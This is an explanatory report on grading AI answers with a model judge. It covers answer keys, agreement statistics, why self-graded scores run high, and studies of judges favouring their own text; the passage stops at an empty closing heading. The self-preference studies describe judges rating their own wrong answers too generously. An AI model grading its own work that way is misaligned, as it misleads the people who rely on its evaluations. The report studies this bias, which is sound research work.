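# Grading AI answers against an answer key: why self-graded scores run high, and how to check the judge

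## What does it mean to grade one model's answers with another?

When a language model answers questions in free text, someone has to read and grade the answers to find out how often it is right. People do this well, but it takes time and money. Researchers therefore often use a second language model to grade the answers, which they call LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The model that answers the questions is the candidate and the model that grades the answers is the judge, though one model can do both.

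Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One example is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The known-correct answer, or key (also called the reference or gold answer), is "Wout Weghorst". A key is useful because it comes from neither the candidate nor the judge. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and its answer and linked a supporting web page. A second person answered the question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

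Suppose one candidate replies "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" and another replies "Virgil van Dijk", a better-known player on the same team. A person can easily tell that the first is right. Exact match, the simplest automatic method, rejects both because it only accepts answers that match the key character for character. A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the key. It grades both replies correctly, but it also accepts "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which Wei and colleagues count as wrong because the extra name contradicts the key.

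Counting shared words does no better here. The usual measure, token-level F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the key and the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. It gives the correct ten-word sentence about Weghorst 0.33 and the wrong six-word answer with both names 0.5. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) object to F1 in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, partly because it suggests degrees of correctness that don't exist and partly because it doesn't take the question into account.

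These failures are common. Kamalloo and Dziri (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked answers by hand on part of NQ-Open, a popular question-answering benchmark, and found that more than half of the failures of string matching were answers that meant the same as a listed key. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had nine candidates answer 400 trivia questions and compared eleven model judges and two string-matching rules with human graders. Exact match agreed with the human grades 26 percentage points less often than the human graders agreed with each other, even though the benchmark lists several acceptable answers for each question.

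### Two different questions for the judge

A model judge can look past differences in wording, but what it needs to know depends on whether it sees the answer key. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) express this difference formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let Q be the question, R the candidate's response, and A(Q) the set of all correct answers to Q. A judge that sees only Q and R must decide whether R belongs to A(Q), that is, whether the response is correct. This is grading without a key, and it is self-grading when the judge and the candidate are the same model. A judge that also sees the key, a, must decide whether R is equivalent to a, given Q, that is, whether the response matches the key. This is grading against a key, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching.

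To grade "Virgil van Dijk" without a key, the judge must have learned who scored, or at least that van Dijk did not. It isn't given the set A(Q), so it has to rely on its training. If it incorrectly learned that van Dijk scored, it will accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. With the key, the same judge only has to determine that "Virgil van Dijk" and "Wout Weghorst" are two different men, which requires no information about the match.

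Chandak and colleagues tried to measure how hard it is to grade answers without an answer key. They ran Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The models either had to produce the answer without seeing any options, or had to judge each option separately, marking the right one true and all the wrong ones false. Success rates in the two conditions were close, and the smaller models were worse at checking than at answering. Judging one answer is probably somewhat easier than this comparison implies, because a single mistake among as many as ten options fails the whole question. Still, the comparison suggests that a model that cannot answer a question is in a poor position to grade it.

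Matching an answer to a key takes some knowledge too. If the key gives "Malia and Sasha" as the names of Barack Obama's children, accepting "Malia and Natasha" requires knowing that Sasha's given name is Natasha. Other answers may require converting units or recognizing that two formulas are equal. For a few kinds of task, matching is harder than checking the answer directly. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for any graph (a network of points and lines) with a cycle in it. A simple program can check a graph for a cycle, but comparing it with a reference graph means deciding whether the two have the same structure, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that.

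The words "given the question" matter in the definition of a match because an answer may not need every detail in the key. For the question "In which city does OpenAI have its headquarters?", "San Francisco" is a full answer even if the key is "San Francisco, California". A match also need not be symmetric. Bulian and colleagues accept an answer that is equivalent to the key or improves on it. Thakur and colleagues told their graders to accept "December 20, in Paris" when the key is "December 20", but to reject "December".

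Grading rules vary. Wei and colleagues give their judge a long prompt with worked examples and three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. A candidate that names Malia Obama but admits it is unsure of her sister's name gets "not attempted". *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades with a much shorter prompt, in which an incomplete answer counts as incorrect, so the same reply could well get a different grade there. The long prompt is also inconsistent about numbers. It requires them to be right to the last significant figure of the key, so 124k matches 120k but 113k does not. Yet it lists 1.75 as correct for a key of 1.73 metres, in an example meant to show that a candidate may leave out the unit. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reprints the example unchanged in the prompt for its judge, GPT-5-mini.

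Being correct and matching the key are equivalent only if every correct answer to the question is a rewording of the key. To meet this condition, SimpleQA excludes questions such as "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both true answers. The question must ask "which city" or "which company" instead.

### Counting the judge's errors

Suppose a judge has graded 100 answers, and people have carefully determined which are correct. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

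| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Answer is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The 8 wrong answers that the judge accepts are false accepts, and the 2 correct answers that it rejects are false rejects. (Many papers use the terms false positives and false negatives.) Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 88 out of 90, or 98%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The judge's grades give the candidate an accuracy of 96%, but its true accuracy is 90%. This 6-point difference is the inflation of the score. It equals the false accepts minus the false rejects, divided by the number of answers.

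This judge agrees with the human grades on 90 answers out of 100, but it accepted most of the wrong answers, which are in the bottom row. Agreement is high because most of the candidate's answers are right and the judge accepts nearly everything. If the candidate were right only half the time and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity, agreement would fall to 59%, and the reported accuracy would be 89% when the true accuracy was 50%.

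Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi correct for this by subtracting the agreement two graders would reach by chance. Both are calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. To calculate chance agreement, kappa uses each grader's own acceptance rate, while pi uses the average of the two rates.

In the table, the people accept 90% of the answers, the judge accepts 96%, and they agree on 90%. Two graders who accepted answers at random at rates of 90% and 96% would agree with probability 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24, and pi is about 0.23. A judge that marked every answer correct without reading it would also agree with the people 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

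Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of their paper and then switched to pi. They switched because kappa takes the gap between the two graders' acceptance rates as given, and a judge's tendency to accept too many answers is part of what we want to detect. For the judge that accepts everything, pi is slightly below zero. The two measures are usually close, and both are in use.

In their trivia study, pi was a better guide than raw agreement to how closely a judge's scores matched human scores. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a candidate a score more than 10 points away from the human one, whereas with pi above 0.8 the gap was at most about 5 points. A judge with a low pi can still be useful to someone who only wants to know which candidate is best, even if its scores are wrong. The rule that accepts any answer containing the key had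 a pi of only 0.64, yet it ranked the nine candidates almost exactly as people did, because its errors affected all of them in much the same way.

### From string matching to model judges

Early question-answering benchmarks such as SQuAD, from 2016, relied on string matching. The other way to avoid reading free text is multiple choice. Frederick J. Kelly introduced it for school tests in 1916, and it still dominates the testing of language models. It makes grading trivial, but the model has to pick an answer instead of producing one, and the options can reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option on MMLU-Pro without seeing the question, and it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

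Systematic study of model judges began with Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, from travel writing to algebra, and they described three ways to judge the replies: compare two answers, score one answer alone, or score one with a reference solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the same three, and recommends a reference for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. MT-Bench supplied references by default for its mathematics and reasoning questions, but GPT-4, the judge, had written them itself in a separate run, so they were not answer keys in the strict sense. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, later found a good number of them faulty.

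SimpleQA followed in late 2024, with questions written so that a model could grade the answers against a short key. Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, two harder benchmarks from 2025, also have a model compare each answer with a key. A capable judge also allows a simpler key. NQ-Open comes with lists of acceptable answers because string matching needs them, but *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* keeps only the best answer from each list and relies on the judge to accept the others as equivalent.

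### Correctness and taste

Much of the research on model judges concerns which reply is better, rather than whether an answer is correct. MT-Bench includes a request for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which could have no answer key, and Zheng and colleagues validated their judges by how often they preferred the same reply as a person. They acknowledge that accuracy, relevance and creativity all go into one score. Arena-Hard is a later benchmark of the same kind. Its prompt, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), instructs the judge to decide which of two answers is better and to consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise.

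A judge can match human preferences well and still be a poor judge of fact, since people too may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. That result measures agreement about preference, and is little evidence of whether GPT-4 would have caught the van Dijk error. This report is about grading for correctness, where a fact determines the grade and Krumdick and colleagues can mark an elegant answer wrong.

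People also agree more about facts than about taste, at least when the answers are short. In the trivia study, human graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Graders agree less on longer answers. Krumdick and colleagues had three annotators grade each of 1,200 model responses, mostly to business and finance questions. The annotators had a worked solution and could answer "not sure". All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses, and the researchers dropped another 14% as too ambiguous.

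## Why does a model approve its own wrong answers?

A language model can approve its own wrong answer because the gap in its training data that caused the error also keeps it from detecting the error. Suppose a model was trained on a lot of text about Virgil van Dijk and almost none about the 2022 match between the Netherlands and Argentina. When someone asks which Dutch player scored, the model answers "Virgil van Dijk" because that is the most likely name given its training data. When someone then asks the same model whether "Virgil van Dijk" is correct, it still has almost no information about the match, and van Dijk is still the most likely name, so it approves the answer.

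Some wrong answers have other causes, such as a slip in arithmetic. In one of the MT-Bench references, GPT-4 calculated the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). It wrote 3 for (−1) × 3, got an area of 0, and concluded the three points lie on a line. The right area is 3. GPT-4 can multiply, so it might well get the sign right on a second attempt. Rechecking can fix a slip like this, though it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

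The same difficulty arises when the judge must decide whether an answer is complete. In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (2024), GPT-4 judged whether GPT-3.5's feedback mentioned every mistake in a program. GPT-4 had to find all the mistakes itself, so if it missed one that GPT-3.5 had also missed, it would call the feedback complete. GPT-4 graded the feedback more favourably than the human expert did, although the two may also have disagreed about what counts as a mistake.

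A more capable judge knows more, but it still can't see information that is missing from the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not establish the cost, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in any of three separate runs, but it found the error when it could also see the passages.

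Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges on a benchmark of claims with source documents. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did much better than the best judge without it. Checking claims against documents is a different task from checking short answers against a key, but in both tasks a judge without the reference lacks the information that separates a right answer from a plausible one.

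### How large is the inflation?

A simple model of the judge gives a formula. Assume that each question has one correct answer, and that the judge works out its own answer and accepts the candidate's answer if the two agree. There are then four cases:

- Both are right. Their answers agree, and the judge correctly accepts.
- The candidate is right and the judge is wrong. Their answers differ, and the judge makes a false reject.
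- The candidate is wrong and the judge is right. Their answers differ, and the judge correctly rejects.
- Both are wrong. The judge makes a false accept if they have made the same mistake, and otherwise rejects. Let c be the share of these questions on which the two wrong answers coincide.

The judge accepts all the answers in the first case and a share c of those in the last, so

judged accuracy = P(both right) + c × P(both wrong).

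The candidate's true accuracy is P(both right) + P(candidate right, judge wrong). Subtracting it from the judged accuracy gives

inflation = c × P(both wrong) − P(candidate right, judge wrong),

which is the rate of false accepts minus the rate of false rejects.

A model that grades itself and always gives the same answer to the same question can't be wrong as a judge where it was right as a candidate, so the last term is zero. When it is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer in both roles, so c is 1. Its judged accuracy is then P(right) + P(wrong), or 100%, and the inflation is 1 minus its true accuracy. That is 10 points for a model that is right on 90% of the questions and 70 points for one that is right on 30%.

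Models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers the World Cup question with "Virgil van Dijk" 80% of the time and with the correct answer, "Wout Weghorst", 20% of the time. If it answers once as candidate and once as judge, the two answers agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it scores 68% on a question it gets right only 20% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, it still scores 68%, which is too low because it now gets the question right 80% of the time. The score is the same in both cases because this kind of self-grading measures how consistent the model's answers are, not how accurate they are.

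The formula also covers a judge that grades other models without a key. Suppose a judge would itself answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and that c is 0.6. It grades a weaker candidate, which is right on 60 questions, and a stronger one, which is right on 85. (The numbers are invented.)

| Out of 100 questions | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52 | 64 |
| Candidate right, judge wrong (false rejects) | 8 | 21 |
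| Candidate wrong, judge right | 18 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 22 | 9 |
| Both wrong with the same answer (false accepts) | 13.2 | 5.4 |
| True score | 60 | 85 |
| Judged score | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| Inflation | +5.2 | −15.6 |

The judge scores the weaker candidate too high and the stronger one too low, mainly because the stronger candidate can answer 21 questions that the judge can't. The candidates' true scores differ by 25 points, but the judge's scores for them differ by only about 4. A perfect candidate would score 70, hardly better than the stronger candidate, because it would agree with the judge only on the 70 questions that the judge gets right. A copy of the judge would score 100, although its true score is 70.

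The stronger candidate's loss is hard to avoid, but the weaker candidate's gain depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the judge's. If their errors were unrelated, the weaker candidate and the judge would both be right on only 42 questions and both wrong on 12. The judged score would then be 49.2, nearly 11 points too low. A judge without a key inflates a weak model's score only if the two tend to fail on the same questions and in the same way, and the extreme case is a model grading itself.

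Real judges are also more lenient than the formula assumes, because they accept some answers that differ from their own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judges on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Its explanation is that most responses look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. Those ratings measured general quality, but a judge that doesn't know who scored against Argentina may well accept a confident answer for the same reason. If the judge in the table also accepted 30% of the answers it would otherwise reject, both scores would rise and the gap between them would shrink further, with the weaker candidate at about 76 and the stronger one at about 79.

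### Judging questions that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a judge's grades depend on its ability to answer the question. They compared a judge without an answer key to a student who couldn't answer an exam question but has to grade other students' answers to it.

Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 business and finance questions in linked pairs, along with reference answers. In one pair, the first question is how an accounting standard treats leases of low-value assets, and the second is how a two-year lease of telephones affects a company's accounts for 2023. To reach the right expense, $7,875, a model must know that telephones can count as low-value assets, which allows the company to spread the payments evenly over the lease, and then do the arithmetic. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, corrected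 the faulty reference answers, and had people grade the models' responses.

The five judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi 4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each judge also answered the questions as a candidate, and the human grades of its answers show which questions it could answer. The judges marked single responses as correct or incorrect, and they chose the more correct of two responses. They did each task with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. When there was a reference, the instructions stated that it was always correct.

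The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human graders on the task of choosing between two responses.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference / own / human | Questions it answered wrongly: no reference / own / human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
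| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with people much less on the questions it had failed. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.30, and Phi 4 did slightly worse than chance. For comparison, METEOR, a formula that counts overlapping words, reached 0.28 over all the questions by picking whichever response had more in common with the human reference.

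Results were worse for marking single responses, which is closer to ordinary grading. On questions the judges had failed, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 without a reference and from 0.56 to 0.81 with the human reference. A second set of prompts, which the researchers wrote from scratch, gave similar results.

Question difficulty can't be the main reason that kappa is lower on the questions a judge fails, because the human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same questions and responses. Difficulty could still have some effect, since those questions are probably harder for every model. Some of the improvement must come from the human graders having the same reference as the judge, with instructions to grade as if it were correct. But sharing a reference doesn't explain why judges with no reference did so much worse on the questions they had failed.

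A judge given its own answer as the reference works much like the judge in the formula, which accepts an answer if it agrees with its own. On questions the judges could answer, using their own references improved the choices of all five. On questions they had failed, kappa fell for four judges and stayed the same for Phi 4, though most of these drops are within the margin of error. Writing out an answer first helps when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, the judge sees its own mistake labelled "reference answer".

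The formula somewhat underestimates the judges. A judge that strictly followed its own answer would reject every correct response to a question it had failed and accept only wrong ones, so its kappa on such questions could never be above zero. But nearly all of the kappas in the study are a little above zero, so the judges must sometimes have recognized a correct response they had failed to produce, or spotted a mistake in a wrong one.

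Krumdick and colleagues also found that, on average, judges accepted wrong responses more often when the responses were their own, whichever kind of reference they had. The difference was especially large with no reference or with the judge's own reference. The human reference narrowed it and reduced both false accepts and false rejects. The formula predicts such a difference because a model shares more mistakes with itself than with other models, though a bias towards its own text could add to it.

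When references contained errors, the judges made few false accepts but many false rejects, because correct responses no longer matched. References unrelated to the question did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one or none. The judges still marked some responses correct when the reference was wrong. Usually they had compared the response with the reference incorrectly, but GPT-4o sometimes detected the error and overrode the reference, as when a reference had swapped the definitions of two retirement products.

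When the researchers also tried references that GPT-4o had written and people had verified, most of the advantage of human-written references disappeared. Evidently, whether the reference is correct matters much more than who wrote it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports a similar result for free-form questions. Models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately once they had the reference, because they could already compare two answers and had lacked only the correct one.

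All five judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested date from 2024, even in the paper's April 2026 revision. Current models can probably answer many of the questions those judges failed, so the problem is probably smaller on this benchmark. But that doesn't show how current models grade the questions they still can't answer.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report more recent evidence from experiments in three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then had it grade answers with and without a reference answer, varying where the reference appeared in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of a judge's decisions in some settings, and a comparison with human grades on a subset of the answers showed that the changes were generally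 for the better. The 85% is the share of decisions that changed, not the share of wrong answers that the judges had accepted. Still, a judge that changes most of its grades when it sees the reference can't have known the answers very well.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study with a newer judge, also found leniency. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a policy assistant for students from 0 to 2, and the judge could see the passages that the assistant had retrieved. The judge's average score for whether the passages supported the answers was almost the same as the human average (1.67 against 1.63). Its average for correctness was higher (1.44 against 1.24), and kappa for correctness was only 0.14. One possible reason is that the passages contain all the evidence about support, but they don't show that an answer is wrong if the assistant failed to retrieve the relevant rule. The study covered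 one run of one small system, and the judge was a different model from the candidate, so it is weak evidence about self-grading.

### Isn't checking easier than solving?

Many researchers expect models to be better at checking answers than at producing them, and for some tasks this is true. Filling in a hard Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in 27 groups of nine squares. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. In both cases, a judge that could never have found the solution can still check it by applying a fixed procedure to the question and the answer, with no other information.

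The World Cup question has no such procedure, because neither the question nor the wrong answer contains the scorer's name. Checking the answer takes the same kind of knowledge the candidate needed to answer correctly.

Many questions fall in between. To check a figure of $7,875 for the telephone lease, a judge has to recall the accounting rule and more or less repeat the calculation. If the candidate shows its working, the judge can check the arithmetic line by line, which is easier than solving the problem. But if the candidate applied the wrong rule and calculated correctly from there, the judge will miss the error unless it can recall the correct rule.

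In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model gains from checking its own work. They had each model write 128 answers to each question, grade them all, and keep the ones it graded best. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers kept minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 50% of all a model's answers are right and 60% of the ones it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. If the model approves everything it writes, the gap is zero, because it keeps every answer.

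On two sets of mathematics problems, the medium-sized and large models gained from checking when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a grade. The smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method of checking, although they could solve some of the problems. Most models also gained nothing on tasks that depend on retrieving information, or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities.

Song and colleagues also had models check each other's answers. The gap grew as the checking model became more capable and shrank as the answering model became more capable. This fits the worked examples, which show that a judge without an answer key helps least when the answering model is strong. The experiments used base models from 2024 and earlier, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

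The best evidence on the other side comes from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), which found that even for facts, checking an answer can be easier than producing one. People often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled, and language models seem to do something similar. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. During training, they repeatedly asked each model to produce the answer, to confirm the right answer, and to reject a wrong one. The models learned to confirm and reject before they learned to produce. For a time, some could tell right answers from wrong ones well above chance but could produce almost none of the right ones. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to check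 them held up better.

They found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor check the most obscure facts, could only check somewhat better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known ones. So a judge without an answer key may catch some factual errors on questions it couldn't have answered. This may partly explain why the kappas in Krumdick and colleagues' study were mostly a little above zero.

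This helps less with self-grading, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests. Davidson and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are harder to reject than others. "Banana", for example, is easier to rule out as the capital of France than "London". In self-grading, the model has to reject its own answer, which is usually the one it rates as most plausible.

Davidson and colleagues also found a kind of false accept that the formula leaves out. They took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on a version with a different answer. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to check, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one. The training sentences never included a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real-world news often omits this too. A judge in this state could correctly name the current holder of an office and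 still accept an answer that named the previous one.

Relying on such a judge can even make answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers to factual questions using reports from a judge that saw the question and the answer but not the source material. The revised answers were less accurate than the originals.

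## Do models favour their own text, or only share their own mistakes?

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accept their own wrong responses more often than those of other models. The two possible causes are the judge's ignorance and self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from others. A judge with self-preference would accept "Virgil van Dijk" more readily from itself than from another model.

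The idea that models recognize and favour their own writing goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had models judge news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Some researchers saw this as a sign of situational awareness, a model's knowledge about itself and its circumstances.

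### Why comparing scores is not enough

The simplest test compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with the scores it gives other models' answers. But if the judge's answers are better, a fair judge would also score them higher.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simulated judge that scores each answer at 0.8 times its true quality, plus a bonus of 0.25 if the judge wrote it. If the judge's answer and another model's both have a quality of 0.5, they score 0.65 and 0.40, and the gap equals the bonus. If the judge's answer has a quality of 0.3 and the other has 0.6, they score 0.49 and 0.48, so the gap is only 0.01 despite the bonus. If the qualities are 0.8 and 0.4, the scores are 0.89 and 0.32, and the gap is more than twice the bonus.

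### Measuring against an outside standard

One solution is to add an independent measure of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had judges choose the better of two answers, one of which was their own. They gave the same pairs to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and took the majority choice of these three models as the gold judgment. The DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

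DBG = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer − share where the gold judgment picks that answer.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. Under the gold judgment, Qwen's answers won 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Qwen would seem to favour itself if it were compared only with Llama, which picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time when judging the same pairs.

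Chen and colleagues derive the score from a model in which the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b). Here δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick its own answer with probability σ(δ), so subtracting σ(δ) leaves the effect of the bias. For a small b, the result is about σ′(δ) × b, where σ′ is the slope of σ. The slope is steepest when the answers are equally good, so the same small bias changes the score more when the answers are close in quality.

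On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 percentage points, while the 14-billion-parameter model had 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. However, a weak model that can't tell good answers from bad ones also gets a high DBG score. Suppose the gold judgment picks a weak model's answers 5% of the time. If the model judges by tossing a coin, it picks its own answers 50% of the time, so its DBG score is 45 points without favouritism.

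The gold judgment also has errors. Chen and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model's answer won 63 pairs according to people and 66 according to the gold judgment, but the two agreed on only 74 pairs.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores as the outside standard and fitted a regression:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (only if the answer is the judge's own) + other terms.

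The constant a varies by judge to account for how lenient or strict each one is. The slope β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores, and γ is the self-preference. The other terms cover the quality being rated, such as completeness or correctness, and any favour the judge shows to models of its own family. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive γ, two older Claude models had a γ near zero, and Llama 3 8B had a negative one, meaning it scored its own answers too low.

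This design is better than a raw comparison, but it still counts some ignorance as self-preference. Suppose a judge detects most of other models' errors but, out of ignorance, few of its own. People mark the judge's own wrong answers down and the judge doesn't, so γ is positive even if authorship has no effect on the judge's grades. The DBG score has the same problem.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

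A better test is whether the judge would have made the same mistake about someone else's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with this control. They began by separating the cases where the judge's own answer was better than its rival from those where it was worse. If A is the share of cases where the judge's answer is better, L the probability that the judge votes for it in those cases, and U the probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, then

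bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − L).

The first product is the credit the judge wrongly gives itself, and the second is the credit it wrongly withholds. The bias is the same quantity as the DBG score. It can be zero even when a judge makes many mistakes of both types, so Roytburg and colleagues focused on U.

Suppose a judge answered "Virgil van Dijk" and must choose between that and "Wout Weghorst". It votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.60. The researchers then replace its answer with a wrong answer from another model, such as "Memphis Depay", and keep "Wout Weghorst" as the rival. If the judge votes for the other model's wrong answer with probability 0.55, only the surplus of 5 points can be self-preference. (These probabilities are invented.)

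Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would report exceeded this control. About half of the experiments still showed statistically significant self-preference beyond it. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Surplus over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
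| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Programming | 25.8% | +10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The first row comes from the data that Chen and colleagues published. The small Qwen model chose its own worse answers half the time and other models' worse answers almost exactly as often, like the judge that tosses a coin. Its high DBG score therefore probably reflected poor judgment. With the control in place, larger models tend to show more self-preference than smaller ones, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues concluded. However, some of these figures rest on few cases. For example, Qwen2.5 72B got only 20 of the mathematics problems wrong.

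The last row gives results from the same kind of test that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each voted for their own worse summaries much less often than for other models' worse summaries. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and that is partly a matter of opinion.

Some of the surplus may still come from the judge's ignorance. A judge that believes van Dijk scored will find "Virgil van Dijk" more convincing than "Memphis Depay", whoever wrote the answers. To address this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, so some self-preference probably exists.

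The control removes votes the judge would also have given to another model's worse answer, but those are still votes for the worse answer. A false accept overstates how often a model is right, whatever caused it, so the 10.4% doesn't mean that self-grades are mostly sound.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. The researchers showed the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and measured how often it picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they took many equal pairs by other models, chose one answer from each pair in advance, and measured how often the judge picked that answer both times. Self-preference is the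 first rate minus the baseline.

When two answers had equal scores, LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of about −23 points. Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. But answers with equal scores can still differ in style. A judge that favours lists, for example, may pick its own answer because that answer contains a list. The baseline doesn't rule this out, since it averages over answers by many models.

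### Does a checklist prevent self-preference?

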